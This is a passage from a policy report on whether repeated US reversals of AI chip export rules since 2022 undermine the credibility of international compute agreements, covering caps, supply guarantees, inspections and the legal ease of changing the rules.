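# Policy reversals and the credibility of compute-based international commitments

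## What is a compute-based commitment, and what makes one credible?

A compute-based commitment is a promise between states to limit, supply or allow checks on the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Compute means both the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems and the chips and data centres that provide it. Governments already use access to compute as a policy tool. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and has rewritten its chip rules several times since, sometimes in opposite directions. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would rest on caps, inspections or guarantees for the same kind of chip. The question is whether the US record makes other states less willing to rely on agreements about compute.

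### Why governments reach for chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers run these operations on thousands of linked, specialised processors. In policy, an advanced AI chip is a processor powerful enough at large-scale AI work to fall under export controls, which forbid selling or transferring listed goods abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules.

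Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons. First, large clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job can't run another at the same time. Third, chips can be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. Fourth, very few firms make them. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

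Outsiders can roughly estimate how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. But Sastry and colleagues point out that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there.

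The supply chain is narrow at several points. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the American firm Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes two more bottlenecks. TSMC also has near-total control of the packaging step that joins processor to memory, and the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of that packaging and memory by value in 2025. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, but a handful of governments can still decide who gets most of the world's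 best chips. Everyone else buys from abroad or rents from foreign-owned data centres, and risks price rises and political interference.

### Restraint, supply and transparency

A restraint commitment caps or pauses the training of AI systems. No state has accepted such a cap, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft of one. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would start at a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk and attaches extra duties to it.

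A supply commitment guarantees access to chips. For example, the United States could undertake to deliver a fixed quantity of chips to an ally every year for ten years. Such commitments matter most to third states (countries other than the United States and China), since few of them could replace a lost supplier. A binding guarantee of this kind is still only an idea, though one existing policy is similar. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes a programme to sell American AI abroad to strengthen ties with allies and reduce reliance on adversaries' systems. But a programme to promote sales creates no duty to deliver, so a buyer whose supplier fails to get a licence loses the chips even though no promise has been broken.

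Transparency commitments consist of declarations and inspections. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the custodians of large computing facilities would report how much AI computation they carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology version in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

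Reporting of this kind has existed only within jurisdictions, as a duty companies owe to public authorities. The EU has its threshold, and a US order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that both relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. He finds that compute proposals between states are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

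The United States and China have agreed to less, and none of it concerns compute. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the time that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

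The official American name for the September arrangement is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives SI the meaning that US law already gave AI and exempts existing rules, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). SI in a recent US document therefore includes ordinary chatbots. By contrast, the "superintelligence" in the title of the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap is a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Some federal agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

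### Credibility as a probability

The credibility of a promise is the probability that others assign to its being kept. It depends on the observer, so Beijing and Tokyo may assign different probabilities to the same American promise. It also depends on how long the promise has to last. Suppose a buyer thinks a supply guarantee has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given year, and treats the years as independent. The chance that it survives ten years is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

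Sometimes a state keeps its word because it wants to do what it promised anyway. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. If he is right, a deal on such terms would also be fragile once signed, because China would have a continuing reason to leave.

A supplier with no interest of its own in keeping a promise may still keep it to avoid losing a deposit, being sued at home or facing retaliation abroad. China answered the US chip controls with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking, and a supplier would have to consider the risk of similar retaliation before breaking a promise.

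The remaining source of credibility is reputation, which is what others infer about a state's future conduct from its past conduct. A state with a good reputation has a reason to keep its promise, since breaking it may make it harder to convince others to accept the next one.

These considerations fit into one line. Let *b* be what the promiser would gain by breaking its word, *c* the penalties it would pay, and *r* the value of the future dealings it would lose. It keeps the promise if

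*b* < *c* + *r*.

Outsiders do not know any of these quantities exactly, so credibility is their estimate of the probability that the inequality will hold when the time comes. If the promiser prefers to comply, *b* is negative and the promise needs no support. Past conduct counts twice because it is also evidence. If a state broke its word last time with little penalty, outsiders learn something about its *b* and *c*.

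### Promises that are best to make now and best to break later

The gain from breaking a promise often appears only after somebody has relied on it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem as time inconsistency. A plan can be the best one for a government to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Patents were one of their examples. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely. Another example was a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. It announces that it will build no dams, but people can see that it would protect them once enough houses stood there, so they build. In both cases, the government has a reason to break its promise because the situation has changed, even though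 its aims are the same and it has made no mistake.

Chip supply works much like the patent. Suppose a supplier state promises a buyer state ten years of deliveries. The buyer first either builds its data centres around the supplier's chips or declines the deal. Once the data centres are built, the supplier then either delivers on the agreed terms or threatens to cut off supply unless the buyer gives way in an unrelated dispute. The numbers below are invented and measure each side's gain compared with no deal.

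| Outcome | Supplier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer declines to rely on the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer relies, supplier delivers | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer relies, supplier threatens a cut-off | 7 | −4 |

Once the buyer has built, the supplier gets 7 from making the threat and only 5 from delivering honestly. The buyer can work this out beforehand, so it declines, and both sides get nothing when both could have had 5. Now suppose that breaking the promise would reduce the supplier's payoff by 3. The threat is then worth only 4, so the supplier does better by delivering, and the buyer can safely build. Because it exposed itself to a penalty, the supplier gets 5 instead of nothing.

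If the buyer is merely unsure what the supplier will do, it should rely on the promise when 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, where *p* is the promise's credibility. This means *p* must be above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A buyer with more to lose would need a higher *p*.

A promise of restraint has the same weakness, because a state may gain most from training a bigger model just when its rivals have stopped. So does an assurance, which is a promise not to impose or reimpose a penalty if the other side complies. A government that lifts chip controls in exchange for inspections has less reason to keep them lifted once its inspectors have the information they wanted. A change of government is a separate hazard, because a new administration may want different things and break a promise that its predecessor was never tempted to break.

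### Leaving, cheating, and changing a rule

Exit risk is the chance that a party openly abandons an agreement, and cheating risk is the chance that it secretly breaks the agreement while claiming to keep it. Verification, which means checking whether another party is complying, helps against cheating. Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible for many AI agreements, given enough political will, although most of the methods they survey would first need years of research.

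Inspectors do little to protect against withdrawal, since a government that announces it is leaving has nothing to hide. The other party then depends on the response window, the time a state has to act after another party breaks or leaves an agreement and before the damage is irreversible. If one party could train a decisive model in three months and the other would need a year to restart its own programme, the window is too short, however good the inspections were.

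Governments change chip rules in public, so a history of such changes bears mainly on exit risk. But exit risk can also increase the risk of cheating, because a state that expects its partner to withdraw has a reason to keep a hidden reserve. Epoch AI found that the share of high-bandwidth memory it could not trace to the four big American chip designers rose to about 38 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of US controls. That buying broke no agreement between the two governments, but keeping an undeclared reserve would be cheating under a treaty that required each side to declare its stocks.

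A policy update, which changes a rule in pursuit of the same aim, is more innocent than a reversal, which withdraws or contradicts the earlier rule or promise. The United States updated its October 2022 chip controls a year later to close gaps in them, whereas Trump's revocation of the reporting order was a reversal. Any lasting compute agreement would need updates, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. *Keep the Future Human* would let its agency lower the cap for that reason. But a foreign government sees only the new text and has to guess the aim behind it.

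An export control is a rule about when exporters need a licence, not a promise to anyone. No foreign government gave anything in return for the October 2022 controls or was assured that they would stay the same, so BIS breaks no agreement when it tightens, loosens or withdraws such a rule. But a government can also bargain over a control, for instance by agreeing to suspend it in return for a concession. The suspension is then an assurance, and reimposing the control while the other side complies would break it.

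Official descriptions of policy fall in between. In 2022, the White House spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of goods. A foreign company might reasonably have planned on that set staying narrow, though nobody had promised that it would.

Other governments may still learn something from a policy change that breaks no promise. A foreign ministry could take it as a sign of how quickly the US government changes course, or of whose interests prevail there, and trust the next American promise less. It could also decide that licensing rules and treaties are so different that a change in licensing rules is weak evidence about whether the US will keep a treaty. Judging which inference is better requires looking at the record of rule changes and the history of other broken commitments.

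## How often have US chip rules been reversed since 2022?

Between October 2022 and 5 December 2026, the US government made fourteen notable changes to its rules on AI chips or on reporting large training runs, counting an announcement and the legal text that implements it as one change. Seven tightened or clarified an earlier rule, and the other seven undid one. All seven reversals came between January 2025 and January 2026, the first year of Trump's second term, and the government got something in return for four of them.

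### The record

The count covers actions that changed who may obtain advanced AI chips, who may obtain the tools, memory or software for making them, or who must report large amounts of compute. It leaves out licences for single buyers, new names on the list of restricted companies, and corrections of drafting errors.

In the table, an update is a change that tightened or clarified a control for the same stated aim. A reversal is a change that undid a rule, an authorisation or an announced policy. A reversal counts as a concession if the government got something in return, either from another state or from the company that wanted to sell. Where BIS imposed a restriction and soon lifted it in a bargain, one row covers both steps and the label applies to the lifting.

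| Date | Change | Class | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips for China | Starting point | Original thresholds: 12 months. Licence requirement: still in force |
| 17 Oct 2023 | BIS sets new thresholds and covers more countries | Update | Still in force, with an exception since January 2026 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden orders reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Starting point | 15 months |
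| 2 Dec 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Update | Still in force |
| 13 Jan 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Update | 4 months, never enforced |
| 16 Jan 2025 | BIS makes chip foundries vet their customers | Update | Still in force |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes the reporting order | Reversal | Still stands |
| 9 Apr 2025 | The government stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Update | 96 days |
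| 13 May 2025 | BIS abandons the Diffusion Rule | Reversal | Still stands; formal repeal in November 2026 |
| 2 July 2025 | BIS lifts its curbs on chip-design software for China | Concession | The curbs lasted about 5 weeks |
| 14 July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume, later for 15 per cent of revenue | Concession | 5 months, until the H200 decision widened it |
| 29 Aug 2025 | BIS withdraws standing authorisations for three foreign-owned chip plants in China | Reversal | Samsung and SK Hynix had held theirs for about 2 years |
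| 10 Nov 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies | Concession | The rule lasted 6 weeks; the suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| 8 Dec 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales to China for a 25 per cent cut; a BIS rule follows on 15 January | Concession | Still in force |
| 13 Mar 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws a draft global licensing rule | Not counted | 15 days under review |
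| 31 May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that older licence rules still apply | Update | Until the November rule |
| 19 Nov 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five countries | Update | In force |

### Three rounds of controls on China

The October 2022 controls required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, and BIS would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic at about the same speed but exchanged data slowly enough to be sold to China legally.

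BIS closed that gap a year later. It dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area. BIS said the 2023 rules reinforced those of 2022 and aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

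The December 2024 rules targeted the supply of parts by placing export controls on high-bandwidth memory, because Chinese-designed AI processors are far less useful without it. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives the rules' purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

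A Chinese buyer could easily have guessed the direction of each round of rules, though not the exact thresholds, because each round tightened restrictions on the same country a little further, for the same stated reason.

### The reporting order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 applied to American developers rather than foreign buyers. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and report how it protected the model and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' size and location. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it.

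The revocation changed nothing for foreign chip buyers, but it matters for compute agreements because a government can't declare its companies' training runs to other states unless the companies first report them to it. The order was the closest thing the United States had to the domestic reporting requirement that a transparency commitment would need.

### The Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip controls from China and some riskier destinations to the whole world. The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, and to export the weights of certain models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The rule covered the weights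 of closed models, whose developers keep them private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that the United States had never before controlled exports of model weights.

Exceptions to the worldwide licence then sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, were largely exempt. Around 150 others could buy chips up to a cap, as Zipp explained in *The Final Countdown* (2025) when the rule came out. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that BIS would have presumed approval for applications from this middle tier. China and other countries under a US arms embargo would be refused, as usual.

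The cap for an ordinary middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Buyers could exceed it by obtaining a special validated status, which required them to accept security and reporting conditions. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards the cap. The middle tier included India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member.

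Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: the requirements would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also promised a replacement.

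The rule lasted 120 days as policy, and exporters never had to obey its main provisions, though it stayed in the printed regulations for another eighteen months. A company in Warsaw or Delhi that had reorganised its purchases around the caps ended up no better off than one that had ignored them.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. Its TPP is about 2,400, half the threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

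On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would also have to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD would have to do the same for its MI308 chip. The April licence requirement stayed in place throughout, but the government changed its position on granting licences twice in four months.

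The H200, which Trump approved for China on 8 December 2025, is a much better chip, with more than six times the H20's processing performance. This time he set the government's share at 25 per cent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that

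- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers;
- the sales will neither delay American orders nor divert factory capacity from them;
- the buyer will screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.

The chips must enter the United States for testing, which lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year.

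Case-by-case review gives a Chinese buyer very little to rely on, because BIS can deny any application without changing the rule. Oddly, a Chinese company now has some hope of getting a license for H200s to use in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes denial if the company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

### The replacement that did not arrive

Nine months after abandoning the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft successor. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. It had no exempt tier of allies. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), drawing on press leaks, describes requirements based on the size of the purchase. Orders of fewer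 than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a simplified process, larger orders would have needed prior approval, and orders of around 200,000 or more would have involved the buyer's government.

Accounts differ on what that government would have had to offer. Freifeld (2026), reporting on the document for Reuters, wrote that the plan considered requiring security guarantees or investment in US data centres. According to Fudan University's account, both were compulsory.

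The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, fifteen days after it appeared on the government's list of rules under review, and gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided. A week before the withdrawal, the department had promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who had seen the draft considered it quite burdensome too. The count excludes the draft because it never bound anyone, and governments often discard drafts. Still, a foreign buyer would have seen the US government condemn a worldwide licence requirement, consider a broader one and drop it, all within a year.

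This left exporters unsure which rules applied, because the Diffusion Rule had replaced parts of the older regulations but BIS was not enforcing it. As Miller & Chevalier explain, BIS dealt with part of the problem in its guidance of 31 May 2026, which reminded exporters that the earlier rules remained in place, including the requirement for a licence to sell chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

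### The rule of 19 November 2026

The most recent change is also among the broadest. BIS issued it but said in the press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). It followed a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the change the first policy response to the scandal, which involves Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

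Its main target is remote access. Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could legally rent time on them in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule regulates the rental of computing power through controls on the chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)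 gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them. A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying its chips also needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, and has exempted the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

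Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. The 2009 and 2014 opinions supported these operators' position when they signed their contracts. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of some of their earlier deployments.

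The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there unusually likely to end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

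Chip foundries also have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer is not restricted. The rule at last formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. Some parts survive, including the worldwide reach of US controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text. As of 5 December 2026, the chip rules had not changed again.

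### Stricter and looser counts

Some of the labels in the table are open to dispute. Stopping the H20 counts as an update because it served the same aim as the 2023 thresholds, but Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with those thresholds and might well call it a reversal. The November 2026 rule tightens the China controls but departs from advice that BIS had given for nearly eighteen years. Counting both as reversals, along with the withdrawn draft, brings the total to ten.

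A stricter definition would count a reversal only if it undid something that already governed trade. That would exclude the reporting order, which bound only domestic developers, and the Diffusion Rule, whose main provisions never came into use. Five cases would remain. In four of them the government got something in return, so those could reasonably be seen as ordinary bargaining.

| What counts as a reversal | Number |
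|---|---|
| Any contradiction of earlier policy, including disputed cases and the draft | 10 |
| Withdrawal of a rule, authorisation or announced policy, with or without a price | 7 |
| The same, if the measure already governed trade | 5 |
| The same, with nothing obtained in return | 1 |

Only one case meets the strictest definition of a reversal, and it hurt an ally. In October 2023 the United States gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants, and the South Korean government announced it as a settled matter. BIS withdrew the permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, after which the companies had to rely on annual licences. No treaty guaranteed the permission, but it looked more like a promise to another country than any other measure in the table that the United States later withdrew.

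How long each measure lasted depends less on how changes are labelled. The China controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 all remain in force in amended form. The US ended or suspended four restrictions from 2025 within about four months: the software curbs, the Affiliates Rule, the H20 stop and the Diffusion Rule. It has also withdrawn permissions, and the H20 lost its licence-free status about a year after it went on sale. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, agreed in trade talks with China, has held so far, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it by two months.

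### Did the aim stay the same?

A foreign government could treat most of these changes as adjustments if they all served one steady purpose. Morrison Foerster sees such a purpose, writing that BIS has expanded its controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", as part of a long effort to limit the compute available to Chinese companies. Considerable evidence supports this view. The announcement that ended the Diffusion Rule included a promise to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries", and came with new guidance against helping to train Chinese models. China was in the forbidden tier before the reversal, and exports to it still required a licence afterwards. Even the H200 decision excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, whose best data-centre versions exceed the 21,000 TPP limit. On this reading, the United States has always denied China the best chips, and the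 definition of "best" has changed because the chips have improved.

The rules' texts point to a larger change in purpose, though. In 2024 the purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI. The January 2026 rule sets conditions to ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. That is a much weaker goal, since it would be met even if China had nearly as much compute as the United States. Fudan University cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, who argued that sales under the rule could substantially increase a rival's compute despite the conditions.

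If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, a 15 per cent payment in August did not make it safer. The administration may have decided that the danger was small and the revenue worth having, but that would mean its judgement of the danger had changed. Fudan University calls the second Trump administration's approach more "transactional" than Biden's, and points to the draft rule's link between chips and investment. A Chinese university is unlikely to be neutral about US export policy, but Miller & Chevalier, an American law firm, also sees export controls turning from a security measure into a tool of foreign policy.

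The argument that US policy has had a constant aim holds for the very best chips, which no administration since 2022 has offered to China. It fails for the chips just below them, which the US first refused to let China buy and later allowed at a price. It also explains little about US policy toward third countries, which has had no consistent direction. In 2024, a Malaysian company could buy H100s without a US licence. In January 2025 the US announced a cap on Malaysia's purchases, and in May it abandoned the plan. A draft rule from February 2026 would have required the company to get US permission, but the draft was dropped in March. Since November, the company has needed a licence.

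## Why can these rules be changed so easily?

The executive branch holds almost all the legal power over chip exports. It can use that power by publishing a rule, writing to a single company, or announcing that it will not enforce an existing rule. None of the changes that a Malaysian chip buyer has faced since 2024 required Congress to vote or BIS to consult the public.

### What the law allows

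The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy and economic interest, and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce lists the controlled goods, decides when exporters need a licence, and is solely responsible for investigating and punishing violations. The Act contains no performance threshold for AI chips, so Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the threshold without going back to Congress.

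Most federal agencies writing rules have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which means publishing a proposal, considering comments on it, and usually waiting at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The text of ECRA on govinfo exempts export controls from nearly all of the Act's requirements, including its sections on judicial review. The exemption is older than the chip controls, since the previous export law, reproduced by Justia, had almost the same wording. ECRA does require the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the regulations, as *§4821 Administrative Procedure* summarises, but neither committee can stop him.

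BIS relied on the exemption for its H200 rule, which took effect on the day of publication without an earlier proposal. More often it issues an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered any comments. The first two rounds of chip controls were interim final rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). So were the rule of November 2026 and the Diffusion Rule. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* pointed out that comments on the Diffusion Rule were due by 15 May 2025, the day exporters had to start complying with most of it.

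Officials can also restrict or allow one company's sales without changing the published regulations. In August 2022, two months before the first public controls, the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Officials have used the same discretion to allow sales, according to a 2025 account in The Wire China based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. BIS approved H20 licences for some Chinese customers before the administration had written Nvidia's 15 per cent payment into any rule, while tens of thousands of other applications went unanswered.

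### A rule suspended by press release

When BIS told its staff in May 2025 to ignore the Diffusion Rule, it expected to publish a formal repeal "shortly", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The repeal took eighteen months, and one attempt failed along the way. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS had planned to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule in the same rulemaking that produced the draft global licensing rule. When the department withdrew that draft in March 2026, that attempt ended too.

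By then Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 required the agency to send it to both chambers and to the head of the GAO before it could take effect, and Congress would then have 60 days to reject it by a fast procedure. ECRA's exemption from public comment does not remove this requirement.

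GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, treated the press release's two announcements separately. The first was a plan to repeal the rule. The GAO agreed with Commerce that this only began a process, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps that a repeal requires.

The second was the order not to enforce the rule in the meantime, and the GAO found against Commerce on it. The law defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that carries out or describes policy. The order met this definition because it came from an agency, applied to every exporter from that day on, and changed policy. Commerce replied that the order was not final, citing a test that courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency. The GAO answered that the test does not apply to Congress's right to review rules. In any case, the order was not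 provisional, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or named any later step that might alter it.

Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. The Review Act exempts internal procedures that have no substantial effect on outsiders, and the GAO had accepted a similar defence for a 2018 Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings. But that memo changed how prosecutors spent their time without changing anyone's legal duties, whereas Commerce had suspended a whole set of licence requirements, reporting duties and exceptions for everybody. Commerce also weakened its case by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" in its letter to the GAO.

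The decision changed little in practice. The GAO cannot compel an agency to submit a rule, and BIS had not submitted the press release when the law firm Pillsbury analysed the decision. The Congressional Record printed the text on 18 May, in a section reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). In other cases, the Senate has treated such printing as allowing a vote. But a resolution rejecting the order would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

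The decision made an already awkward position worse for exporters. Pillsbury advised them that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. Counted from May 2025, that period ends well after Trump's term, so a company that relied on the press release had to consider what a different administration might do.

Nineteen days after the decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that older licence rules still applied. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had merged the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China into a worldwide requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing, so exporters needed the reminder. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), officials would enforce the worldwide requirement only against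 companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

For eighteen months, the text of the regulations was a poor guide to what American officials would do. That is a problem for any compute agreement that relies on domestic law. If the United States promised to require its developers to report large training runs, it could keep the requirement in law but tell its staff not to enforce it.

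### Who wanted the changes

The law has been this permissive since 2018, but every reversal in the record dates from January 2025 or later, so something besides the law must have changed.

A change of party can't fully explain the reversals. Trump's administration dropped Biden's reporting order and Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office, but it also undid several of its own measures, including the H20 stop and the curbs on chip-design software.

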